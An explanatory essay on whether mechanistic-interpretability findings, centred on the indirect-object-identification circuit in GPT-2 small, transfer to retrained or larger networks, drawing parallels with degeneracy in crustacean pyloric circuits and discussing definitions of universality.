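# Do interpretations of one trained neural network transfer to other networks with the same behavior?

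## Trained networks, random seeds and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers try to describe the computation as an algorithm that a person can follow, much as a programmer might reconstruct readable source code from a compiled program. The work is slow, so they usually study one network, but they often state their conclusions more generally, for example as findings about how language models keep track of names. Whether an interpretation of one network holds for others with the same behavior is a separate question, and the answer may depend on which other networks are considered and how detailed the interpretation is.

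*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes a certain kind of sentence, and attributed this behavior mostly to 26 of the model's components. Suppose that another network, either a copy of GPT-2 small trained again from scratch or a larger model of the same family, also completes these sentences correctly. The interpretation transfers if it describes how that network completes them, at the same level of detail. Neuroscientists would not assume that it does, because they have found living circuits with very different parameters that produce nearly the same output, a property they call degeneracy.

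### Weights, activations and seeds

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. Its weights are numbers learned during training and fixed afterwards; GPT-2 small has about 124 million. Its activations are the intermediate results, which depend on the input. An interpretation is an explanation of how the weights turn some activations into others.

Training starts with random weights and adjusts them after each batch of data to reduce the network's prediction error. The training recipe consists of the architecture, the data, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights) and the settings. The random seed fixes whatever the recipe leaves to chance. In *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the seed determines the starting weights and the composition of the training batches. The software shuffles the documents before packing them into sequences, so runs with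 different seeds train on different sequences drawn from the same collection of text. A retrained copy in this sense has the same recipe as the original but different weights.

### Inside a transformer

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its own results back:

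$$h^{l} = h^{l-1} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

Here $h^{l}$ is the stream at one position after layer $l$, $a^{l}$ is the contribution of the attention heads, and $f^{l}$ is the contribution of the MLP, or feed-forward, sublayer. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, then adds up transformed copies of their contents in proportion to those weights. An MLP works on each position separately, and its hidden units are called neurons. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, which determine the probabilities for the next token.

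A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the example of a model that encodes "animal" and "pet" in its activations when it processes the token "dog". Many neurons respond to several unrelated features. One proposed reason is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning them to overlapping directions in the space of activations.

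Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a tool for finding such directions. An SAE is a small auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of a language model while the model's own weights stay frozen. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) present in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an activation vector $x$ first becomes a list of coefficients and then a reconstruction:

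$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{\top}c$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimizes $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \alpha\lVert c\rVert_1$, where the first term penalizes bad reconstruction and the second pushes most coefficients toward zero. Each row of $M$ is a candidate feature. One row that Cunningham and colleagues examined was active mainly on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the score of "s" as the next token, as one would hope of an apostrophe feature. Later SAEs, such as those in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), learn separate matrices for encoding and decoding.

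A circuit describes how a network gets from input to output. It is a subset of the network's components and their connections that carries out a particular behavior. The components can be features, which describe what the network represents. They can also be whole attention heads, the coarser units that Wang and colleagues used.

### Testing what a component does

Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means removing its contribution, and measuring how much the network's performance drops. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the output's usual average. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation instead, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set of sentences. This removes the information that varies across the set and keeps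 what is constant.

An interchange intervention goes further by testing what information a component carries. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three numbers. To test the hypothesis that a particular location in the network stores the sum of the first two, one can run the network on (1, 2, 3), where the answer is 6, but replace the activations at that location with those from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the network now adds 4 + 5 to the remaining 3 and returns 12. When the prediction holds for every pair of inputs, the location plays the causal role that the hypothesis gives it. Being able to read the sum off the activations would not show this, because a network can hold information that it never uses.

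Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) reports that researchers can sometimes change a model's knowledge of a concept by editing one part of the model, even when they have strong evidence that a different part stores it.

### Indirect-object identification

Wang and colleagues studied indirect-object identification (IOI), which has become a standard test case. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Here, the correct next token is the indirect object, "Mary". A simple algorithm can solve the task by collecting the names so far, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and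 the difference between the two logits averaged 3.56.

Their circuit works roughly as follows. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction Heads, which elsewhere continue repeated sequences, work with Previous Token Heads to supply the same signal by another route. At the last token of the prompt, four S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) pass the signal on, which makes three Name Mover Heads attend less to "John". The Name Mover Heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. Two Negative Name Mover Heads make "Mary" a less likely output, which the authors speculate may be a hedge against confident mistakes.

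The seventh class, Backup Name Mover Heads, was a surprise. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover Heads at once, the logit gap fell by only 5%. Other heads that had contributed little before took over the copying, and the class consists of the eight most influential of these.

The circuit is a historical starting point and has been well tested, but it only partly explains GPT-2 small, so any test of whether it transfers begins with an incomplete account of the original network. With everything outside the circuit mean-ablated, the remaining heads kept 87% of the logit gap, which is a good score, but the circuit did badly on a harder test. If it contained everything relevant, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should do similar damage to both. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that violated this and found some for which the two results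 differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole original gap. They also left the MLPs out of their interventions.

There is already some evidence about the retrained copy. A Stanford project trained five models with GPT-2 small's architecture and the same recipe, changing only the seed. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, applied interchange interventions to these five and to OpenAI's original, using pairs of prompts that differ in which name is repeated. They looked for the smallest set of heads whose outputs at the last token, when swapped between the two prompts, switch the answer more than 90% of the time. All six models were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate, but the original needed three heads and each of the other five needed two. Part of this difference may come from the recipe, since OpenAI trained its model on a different collection of text. But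 when they raised the threshold to 95%, the number also varied among the five models that share a recipe, with some needing two heads and others three.

This difference is real but limited. A model can move from two heads to three because its best pair succeeds slightly less often than the threshold requires, and counting heads doesn't establish whether the three-step algorithm is the same. The early evidence on the larger model, GPT-2 medium, was even thinner. In a preliminary look, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads with a direct effect on the output, but not all of these attended to the two names, which suggested something more complicated than name moving.

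### Three meanings of "same behavior"

Two networks can have "the same behavior" in at least three senses. In the weakest sense, they have equal test accuracy, meaning they answer the same share of test questions correctly. In a stronger sense, they give the same outputs on a given set of inputs, including the same mistakes. In the strongest sense, they give the same outputs on all possible inputs, so they compute the same function.

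Two networks can be equally accurate and still give different answers. If each answers 70% of a set of two-way questions correctly, they may err on entirely different questions and so disagree on 60% of the set. At 99% accuracy they can disagree on at most 2%, which makes IOI a comparatively favorable case. Even on IOI, networks that prefer the same names can give them different probabilities. GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of 49%, and a network that gave it 90% could have the same accuracy. Measured accuracy also depends on the test. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% for GPT-2 small on IOI, about twenty points below the figure from Wang and colleagues, who used their own templates and tested only whether the correct name scored higher than the wrong one.

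Networks trained from different random seeds can be equally accurate but give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, apart from two outliers. Their agreement on individual answers was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If a test had four equally popular options, two runs with that kappa would give the same answer on about 62% of questions.

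Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared whole probability distributions over the next token in the same family of models. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$, which is zero only when the distributions $p$ and $q$ are identical. Between roughly step 256 and step 2,000 of training, runs with different seeds became less similar even as each got better at prediction. Among larger models, runs of the same size later became more similar again, but runs of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started.

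Agreement on one set of inputs does not guarantee agreement on others either. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, point out that two networks may agree because the inputs are easy, and that unusual inputs tend to reveal their differences. In the IOI task, for example, when Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned "Mary" again, so that both names were repeated, GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time. A second network with the same near-perfect score on the ordinary templates might do much better on these sentences, or fail on different ones.

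Testing cannot establish that two language models give the same output on every input, because there are too many inputs to try. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts. Establishing equality on all inputs requires a proof, and proofs are available mainly for small or specially constructed networks. He and colleagues built two such networks, a recurrent network of four noisy units and a simple feed-forward chain. Their input–output relations are exactly the same at a chosen delay, although their internal organization differs.

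Most comparisons of circuits across trained networks establish only that the networks are equally accurate, which does not show that they compute the same function. If their circuits differ, the networks may be computing different functions rather than the same function in different ways.

### Why transfer matters

The most obvious reason to want interpretations to transfer is that analyzing each network separately takes a lot of work. Wang et al. traced their circuit backwards from the output, one group of heads at a time, and skipped some checks on the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads for lack of time. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test exhaustively. He et al. tested every subset of only 14 candidate heads per model, which still required more than 33 million combinations of subset and prompt pair for each model.

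*Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) cites findings that circuits in large models are denser and harder to isolate, so direct analysis is weakest on the models that people use most. Much of the field's research is therefore on small models, in the hope of learning about large ones. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit to a model organism in biology, a species studied to learn about others. Universality is the claim that independently trained networks develop similar features and circuits. According to Rai and colleagues, insights from small models carry over to large ones if this claim is true, and every new model needs its own investigation if it is false.

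Developers regularly replace their models with retrained versions, and a monitoring tool that reads a particular head may not work on the next version. The circuit can shift even within a single training run. In one of the GPT-2 copies, He and colleagues found that the number of heads needed at the 95% threshold rose from two to three and returned to two over the second half of training, while accuracy stayed above 97%.

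Some researchers have begun to check whether their findings hold across random seeds. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads come to resolve ambiguous words, drew its main results from two models, with 14 million and 410 million parameters. It described generalization across seeds as an open question and repeated part of the analysis on nine more seeds of the smaller model. Repeating an analysis this way is practical at 14 million parameters but rarely at the scale of commercial systems.

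## Different circuit parameters, same output: the finding in neuroscience

Crabs of one species are a little like copies of a network trained from different seeds. Every healthy crab uses the same few nerve cells to move its stomach, but the electrical properties of those cells differ severalfold between crabs. This is called degeneracy, a term older than the crab results, and Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally set out the concept for biology in general in 2001.

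### Degeneracy and redundancy

Degeneracy, as Edelman and Gally define it, means that elements with different structures perform the same function or produce the same output (reported in Chervyakov, Sinitsyn and Piradov, 2016, *Variability of Neuronal Responses*). The genetic code is the usual example, because several different triplets of nucleotides encode the same amino acid. Redundancy means that identical elements perform the same function. Two identical electric pumps in a cellar are redundant, while a pump and a drain that both keep the cellar dry are degenerate. The difference matters when conditions change. A power cut, for example, would stop both pumps but not the drain.

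To apply the definition, a researcher has to decide what counts as the output and what counts as a different structure. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, give the example of two states of a spinal circuit that bend a joint by 43° and 47°. The two are equivalent if the output of interest is the rough size of the movement, but not if it is the timing of the nerve impulses. Structure is harder to define. No two sets of biological measurements are numerically equal, so if any numerical difference counted as a different structure, almost everything in an animal would be degenerate. Paclet and Duprat therefore compare effects instead of structures, and call two circuits degenerate only if some change of conditions makes their outputs diverge. Researchers who model small circuits usually require only different parameters and similar outputs.

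Degeneracy can hold between parts of one system, as with the Backup Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, or between whole systems. The closer parallel to transfer between networks is a population of animals that each have their own version of a circuit.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

The best-known evidence is a 2004 modeling study by Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder. They studied the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of nerve activity that moves part of the stomach in lobsters and crabs. The neurons that produce it are in the stomatogastric ganglion. Because there are few of them and researchers can recognize the same neuron in every animal, the circuit is unusually easy to compare between animals.

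Each cycle of the rhythm has three phases. A pacemaker group, made up of the AB and PD neurons, fires a burst of impulses first, followed by the LP neuron and then the PY neurons. All the synapses (connections between neurons) in this circuit are inhibitory, so the pacemaker silences the other cells, and they fire on the rebound when the inhibition ends. LP fires before PY because it rebounds sooner.

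A neuron's behavior depends on its ion channels, which are pores that let electric current through the cell membrane. The conductance of a type of channel measures how easily current passes through it. A synapse has a conductance too, which is its strength. In the model, the current through a synapse is

$$I_s = g_s\, s\,(V_{\text{post}} - E_s)$$

Here $g_s$ is the strength of the synapse, $s$ rises from 0 toward 1 as the sending neuron becomes active, $V_{\text{post}}$ is the receiving neuron's voltage, and $E_s$ is the voltage at which no current flows through the synapse. The larger $g_s$ is, the more strongly one neuron can inhibit the other.

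Prinz and her colleagues reduced the circuit to three model neurons, treating the pacemaker group as one cell and the PY neurons as another, with seven synapses between them. Four of the synapses could take five strengths: 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens (nS). The three synapses onto PY could also take a sixth value, 1 nS. There were five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with its own mixture of eight channel conductances. That makes

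$$5^4 \times 6^3 \times (5 \times 5 \times 6) = 20{,}250{,}000$$

different networks, and they simulated every one.

They then classified a network's rhythm as "pyloric-like" if the pacemaker finished its burst before LP began, and LP both started and stopped before PY did. Of the networks, 4,047,375, or 20%, met this definition. For a stricter test, they measured 15 features of each rhythm, such as the cycle period, the lengths of the bursts and the gaps between them, and required all 15 to be within two standard deviations of the average in recordings from 99 lobsters. This left 452,516 networks, or 2.2% of the total.

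The networks that passed differed widely. All 150 combinations of neuron versions appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses covered their whole range, from absent to 100 nS. The researchers highlighted one pair whose voltage traces looked very similar, although every conductance plotted for the two networks differed by at least a factor of three.

Networks could pass the 15-feature test and still behave differently. For instance, it accepted any cycle period between 0.95 and 2.07 seconds. To check whether this explained the variation in circuit parameters, Prinz and her colleagues picked a fast, a medium and a slow network and, for each one, collected the networks that came within 10% of it on all 15 features. The three groups contained 534, 633 and 207 networks. Even within these groups, most synapses still varied over the full range.

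The synapse from LP to PY was almost always weak in the networks that passed. It was stronger than 3 nS in only 0.1% of them and never stronger than 30 nS. It is also weak in living animals. The fast, medium and slow groups had different versions of the pacemaker, which suggests that the pacemaker's own speed largely sets the speed of the whole circuit.

Each of the other six synapses could take any value in its range, but only if the rest of the network suited that value, and nearly 98% of the combinations failed the strict test. The pacemaker inhibits each follower through a fast synapse and a slow one. In the successful networks, the fast synapse onto LP tended to be strong and the slow one weak, while the slow synapse onto PY tended to be strong. This arrangement helps LP recover first.

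### What a database of models can establish

Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues (2007), in *Models wagging the dog*, disputed the conclusion that real circuits have widely varying parameters. Their main objection was that no one had shown that circuits with completely different configurations can produce the similar behavior recorded in experiments. They compared the conclusion with their own experiments and models, questioned whether model databases suit this kind of question, and judged that the matter was still open.

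An exhaustive search finds combinations that work in the model, but it doesn't show whether any lobster uses them. The 2.2% also depends on which strengths the researchers chose to try, so it doesn't estimate how common working circuits are in nature. The share would have been lower if they had tried more values near 100 nS for the LP-to-PY synapse.

Some networks that worked in the simplified model may also fail in an animal. Prinz and her colleagues noted that all their model neurons behaved regularly in isolation, whereas real neurons may be chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in their state grow and their activity never settles into exact repetition. A circuit containing a chaotic neuron can keep a steady rhythm only if every neuron receives input from another, so some of the networks with missing synapses might not have worked with chaotic cells. In *Probing the Dynamics of Identified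 Neurons with a Data-Driven Modeling Approach*, Nowotny, Levi and Selverston (2008) isolated the LP neurons of six lobsters and found that they fired irregularly. A detailed model fitted to one of these neurons was chaotic over a wide range of conditions, which gives the concern some support.

The same experiments also supported part of the original conclusion. The average interval between impulses ranged from about 47 to 204 milliseconds across the six cells, and the cells varied more in isolation than LP neurons do inside the intact circuit, so a consistent rhythm evidently does not require identical cells. The cells were more alike in their responses to injected current. In all six, a more inhibitory current produced shorter bursts and longer gaps between them. In the fitted model, some parameters had to be close to particular values, while others could take almost any value. Nowotny,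 Levi and Selverston thought the truth probably lay between a fixed genetic blueprint and complete freedom. The database results are compatible with that view, since one synapse was tightly limited and six could vary widely.

The 2004 simulations were also limited to the pyloric circuit's ordinary state. In a living animal, chemicals called neuromodulators alter the neurons and synapses and switch the circuit between rhythms. Prinz and her colleagues remarked that requiring networks to work under neuromodulation too could reduce the number of solutions and narrow their parameter ranges. Paclet and Duprat add that a search under one condition does not show whether the solutions are interchangeable. Two networks with the same rhythm at rest might respond differently to a change, and Bernard (2023) notes in *Brain's Best Kept Secret* that warming leaves the pyloric rhythm stable in some crabs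 but not in others.

### Variation measured in animals

Direct measurements answer the part of the objection that models cannot. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) summarizes the experimental work and reports two- to sixfold variation in many of the parameters that matter to the ganglion's activity.

Some of these measurements come from single LP neurons in crabs. Three potassium currents varied two- to fourfold between animals, and so did the amounts of messenger RNA for the corresponding channels. Messenger RNA is the copy of a gene that a cell uses to build a protein, so its amount indicates how many channels the cell is making. Each crab also has two PD neurons, which had similar amounts of messenger RNA for two of the channel genes, while PD neurons from different crabs did not. Measurement error is therefore unlikely to explain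 the whole spread, since it would also affect two cells from the same crab.

Later experiments measured the parameters and the rhythm together. Across 69 crabs, the cycle period ranged from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds, but each neuron started and stopped firing at nearly the same fraction of the cycle in every animal, with a standard deviation of at most 5% of a cycle. In 22 crabs, the strength of the synapse from PD to LP had a standard deviation of about 40% of its average. In 15 crabs, a current that a neuromodulator switches on in LP varied almost sixfold.

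A parameter could vary this much without disrupting the rhythm for two reasons. It may not matter over that range. For example, once a synapse is strong enough to silence its target, making it stronger may change nothing. Alternatively, the parameter matters but other parameters compensate for it. If the parameter doesn't matter, a good explanation of one animal would leave out its value, so the explanation could still apply to another animal. If other parameters compensate, the values in one animal are wrong for another, though a statement about how those values must be related may hold for both.

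The crabs provide some evidence of compensation. LP receives inhibition from both AB and PD, and when one of these synapses was strong, the other tended to be weaker (a correlation of −0.46). As a result, the total inhibition varied less across animals than either part did. Its standard deviation was 19% of the average, compared with 33% for AB and 41% for PD. This kind of compensation is not universal, however. In *Inter-Animal Variability in Activity Phase Is Constrained by Synaptic Dynamics*, Anwar, Martinez and colleagues (2022) found no linear correlations between LP's synaptic inputs and its voltage-gated currents (those through channels that open and close with the cell's voltage).

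The crabs' rhythms were similar but not identical, and some of the differences correlated with the circuit parameters. For example, LP tended to fire later in the cycle in animals with a strong PD synapse (correlation 0.77). The parameters also varied much less in the animals than in the models. The measured range was two- to sixfold, while a synapse in the database could vary more than thirtyfold, from 3 to 100 nS, even excluding the networks that lacked it. The samples are small, and more animals would probably widen the measured range. The measurements confirm that working circuits differ substantially, but not that animals use the more extreme solutions in the database.

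### Which parameters have to differ?

Günay, Doloc-Mihu and colleagues (2019) argued in *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit* that in the circuit controlling the leech's heartbeat, only the synapses have to differ between animals to explain why individuals behave differently, even if channels vary too. The leech has two heart tubes. One pumps in a wave from rear to front while the other contracts almost all at once, and the two switch roles every few minutes. Motor neurons along the body time these contractions. The study focused on the motor neurons in segments 8 and 12, which receive inhibition from the same four types of interneuron.

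For each of six leeches, Günay and colleagues had recordings of the interneurons' impulses, the strengths of their synapses and the motor neurons' output. They fed the recorded impulses into a computer model of the motor neurons and checked whether it reproduced that animal's output on 18 measures, including the delay between the two segments. This test was stricter than the lobster one because each model had to match a particular animal, not just fall within a population's range.

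They first kept the relative strengths of the synapses at their measured averages and varied the channel conductances and the overall synaptic strength. For one of the leeches, a search of 12,061 combinations found no model that met all the targets. They then fixed the channel conductances at a single set of values for all the animals and let each synapse vary within one standard deviation of its measured strength. This produced working models of all six leeches, including 2,088 for the leech with none in the first search. Changing the channel conductances could not make up for the wrong relative synaptic strengths.

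The result shows that channel conductances need not differ between leeches, but they may still differ, since Günay and colleagues could not measure them in the six animals. The model's design may also favor synapses over channels. The model received its rhythm from recorded interneurons, so its motor neurons only had to follow their input with the right delay. In the pyloric circuit, the neurons generate the rhythm themselves, so channels probably matter more there.

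*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* (2025) describes 100 models of the circuit, each with the same three cells and seven synapses as the models in the 2004 study. Each had 27 channel conductances and seven synaptic ones, with values spread over wide ranges. The researchers changed the conductances at random, by up to 100% of their starting values, and recorded how often the rhythm survived. In all 100 models, changing the channel conductances disrupted the rhythm more than changing the synaptic ones.

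This does not contradict the leech result, because one study concerns the changes that a working circuit can tolerate and the other concerns the differences that explain why individuals have different outputs. Together, though, they undermine any general rule about which parameters are free to vary, because synapses are the critical quantity in the leech's motor neurons but the one that can change more in the pyloric models.

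### How far the finding reaches

Chervyakov and colleagues class the pyloric result as parametric degeneracy, in which one network produces similar activity with many combinations of parameter values. They distinguish this from structural degeneracy, in which different groups of neurons perform the same function. Two of the 2004 networks shared their cell types and their list of possible connections, and their outputs were very similar but not identical. Bernard's description of them can obscure the distinction, because he says they have "completely distinct" channel and synapse properties and "exactly the same output". He adds that some components of a system may be indispensable.

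All 20 million networks had the same basic design. Prinz and her colleagues had selected the 16 model neurons from a database of almost 1.7 million because they behaved like lobster neurons in isolation. The pacemaker models already produced bursts at about the right speed, and the LP models already rebounded from inhibition sooner than the PY models. The seven possible synapses were all inhibitory and ran between fixed pairs of cells. Setting a synapse's strength to 0 nS removed it, but no network could gain a new connection, an excitatory synapse or another type of neuron.

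The outline of the mechanism, in which a pacemaker inhibits two followers that then rebound in turn, was therefore largely built into the search. The search showed how many different sets of strengths can implement that mechanism. The animal measurements are similarly limited, because they compare the same identified neurons and synapses in different individuals. The evidence establishes that parameters can vary widely, in suitable combinations, under a largely shared wiring plan. It does not establish that any mechanism can produce the rhythm, or whether circuits with different wiring plans would produce it.

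## What universality claims say and what counts as the same mechanism

Two crabs' pyloric circuits have the same wiring but different conductances, so whether they count as the same circuit depends on which of these one compares. Similarly, many interpretability researchers expect separately trained artificial networks to become alike inside, but they have meant different things by "alike", and some versions of the claim are much harder to satisfy than others.

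### From convergent learning to universality

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) tested whether separately trained networks learn largely the same features, which it called convergent learning. Li and colleagues trained four image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The networks had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting weights, and their accuracies ranged from 58.65% to 58.84%. For each unit in one network, Li and colleagues found the unit in the same layer of another network whose activations correlated best with its own across the validation images.

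In the first layer, many units had nearly perfect counterparts, but 17% had none with a correlation above 0.5. This share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth. The researchers found much the same matches when they replaced correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships.

Two networks can represent the same information even when some of their units have no counterpart. One network might divide the variety of human faces among six units and another among five, so a one-to-one matching would leave one unit unmatched. Li and colleagues therefore tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network. In the first two layers a few units were usually enough (4.7 on average in the first, 2.5 in the second), which suggests that small groups of units represent the same information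 but divide it up differently. In the deeper layers the predictions were poor even when they could use every unit. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks had learned different things there or the prediction method had failed.

Five years later, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed a broader claim, which they called universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The claim covers circuits as well as features, so the connections between features should match too. It also covers networks with different architectures and training data, whereas Li and colleagues had compared four networks that shared both.

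The evidence came from two kinds of unit in image classifiers. Curve detectors respond to curved edges at a particular angle, and high-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other. Olah and colleagues found both in four architectures, and also saw such low-level features recur in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They called this evidence anecdotal, and could not say whether most features recur across networks or low-level visual features are an exception.

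Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in its strongest sense, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features". Researchers could then identify a feature once and look it up whenever they studied a new network. If the claim was mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. They also allowed for a middle case, in which some lessons transfer between models and researchers must learn others afresh for each one.

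The standard of proof for universality claims is demanding. Two units can have highly correlated activations and still detect different things. For example, one might detect fur and the other dogs' bodies, which usually appear in the same photographs. To meet this standard, researchers would have to establish what a feature is, find it in many networks, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects it to other features. The matches that Li and colleagues found do not meet it, because they show only that the units respond alike to ImageNet photographs.

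Research on language models has made no more progress on this question. According to *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on how networks change during training, researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 small typically do not know whether it exists in GPT-2 medium, in a run with a different seed, or at an earlier stage of training.

### Strong and weak universality

A universality claim can be false only if it specifies which networks it covers, which internal property they share and how close the match must be. For example, one could claim that in any two networks trained with the 2015 experiment's recipe, every unit has a counterpart in the same layer with a correlation above 0.5. The experiment's results refute this claim in all five layers. For the first two layers, the results are consistent with the weaker claim that most units have such a counterpart, but they refute it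 for the other three.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, distinguished a strong form of the universality hypothesis from a weak one. In the strong form, all networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. In the weak form, networks share underlying principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits. Chughtai and colleagues reverse-engineered small networks that had learned to combine elements of mathematical groups, and judged the evidence compelling for the weak form and against the strong one.

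Two networks trained with the same recipe but using different circuits are enough to refute strong universality. Weak universality is harder to refute because "underlying principles" could cover almost anything that two networks have in common. It becomes testable once someone lists the possible implementations. Chughtai and colleagues did this for their task by describing a family of circuits and claiming that each network uses some selection from it. A network that solved the task any other way would be a counterexample.

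A later survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), defines the terms differently. It defines strong universality as convergence of internal representations, and weak universality as convergence of algorithms or recurring computational patterns. It discusses both under the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that networks approach a common way of representing the world. Two networks with matching representations but different circuits would support strong universality under the survey's definitions but count against it under the 2023 definitions. The survey also finds more support for weak universality than for strong, but this agrees less with the 2023 result than it appears to, because the two results concern different properties.

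The choice of networks matters as much as the choice of property. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compares generalizing across networks to drawing conclusions about a population from a sample. A pollster knows which voters the sample is supposed to represent, but a researcher who finds a circuit in GPT-2 small has a sample of one and might intend a claim about other runs of the same training recipe, about larger models or about all language models. The researcher also can't easily draw a fair sample from the broader populations, because the available models reflect the research and commercial interests of the organizations that built them.

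### A ladder of sameness

There are at least six levels at which two networks could have "the same mechanism". They are listed here roughly from strictest to loosest.

| Level | The networks match if | They may still differ in |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | every weight has the same value | nothing |
| Weights up to symmetry | a change that leaves the function exactly as it was turns one set of weights into the other | the order of heads or hidden units |
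| Representations | a simple map, such as a linear one, turns one network's activations into the other's | which components produce those activations |
| Component roles | both have components that do the same jobs | how those components connect |
| Circuit graph | the important components influence one another in the same pattern | the details of what each one computes |
| Algorithm | the same sequence of steps describes both computations | which components carry out each step |

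Two networks with the same weights, exactly or up to symmetry, also match at every other level. Matching at one intermediate level doesn't guarantee matching at another. Two networks can have heads that do the same things but are connected differently, or heads that are connected the same way but do different things.

Indirect-object identification (IOI), in which the model must choose "Mary" over the repeated name "John", shows how networks can match at one level and differ at another. Suppose we reorder the 12 heads in one layer of GPT-2 small, moving each head's weights with it. The residual stream receives the sum of the heads' outputs, so the network still computes exactly the same function, but its weights now match the original only up to symmetry. A head's number within its layer, such as the 6 in Wang and colleagues' Name Mover Head 9.6, therefore cannot be part of an interpretation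 that anyone expects to transfer.

Retrained copies differ by more than a reordering, but their representations might still match at some point in the computation. For example, a linear map could turn one network's residual stream at the last token into the other's, even if one network relied mainly on two heads to write the answer there and the other relied on three. An interpretation of what the stream contains would then transfer, but a count of the heads would not. He and colleagues found a difference of this size between OpenAI's GPT-2 small and its five retrained copies, although they did not compare the representations.

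To decide whether two networks have components with the same role, researchers need a test for the role and a passing score. Wang and colleagues tested Name Mover Heads with a copy score. They simulated what a head would output if it attended entirely to a name, and counted how often that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most. All three Name Mover Heads scored above 95%, while an average head scored below 20%.

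Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for name mover heads in Pythia, a family of open language models trained the same way and differing mainly in size. They accepted heads with a copy score above 10% if ablating them also reduced the model's preference for the correct name. The 10% threshold alone could admit heads that would look ordinary in GPT-2 small, so the ablation requirement probably rules out many of the heads that pass it. The claim that both models have name movers is therefore weaker than it would be if both sets of heads had to pass at 95%.

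A component's role can also mean either what it does locally or what it contributes to the task. Copy-suppression heads lower the score of a token that appeared earlier in the text and that the model is already predicting. In GPT-2 small, these heads reduce the score of the correct name, which hurts performance. In Pythia, Tigges and colleagues found that they mostly reduce the score of the repeated name, which helps. The heads do the same thing locally in both families but have opposite effects on the task. If someone who knew only the GPT-2 small circuit ablated these heads in Pythia to improve its performance, they would make it worse.

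Networks that follow the same algorithm can have different circuit graphs. Larger Pythia models use both Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads to detect that "John" occurs twice, but Pythia-160M doesn't use Duplicate Token Heads. At every size from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the model detects the repeated name, steers attention away from it and copies the other name. A diagram of a larger model's heads would therefore be wrong for Pythia-160M, even though both models follow these three steps.

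Networks can give the same answers using different algorithms. A network could output the name that occurs only once, or the name that is not the grammatical subject of the last clause. Both rules give "Mary" on ordinary IOI prompts. On the prompts with an extra sentence about Mary, the second rule still gives "Mary", but the first has no answer. GPT-2 small makes more errors on those prompts, as one would expect if it relied on the first rule.

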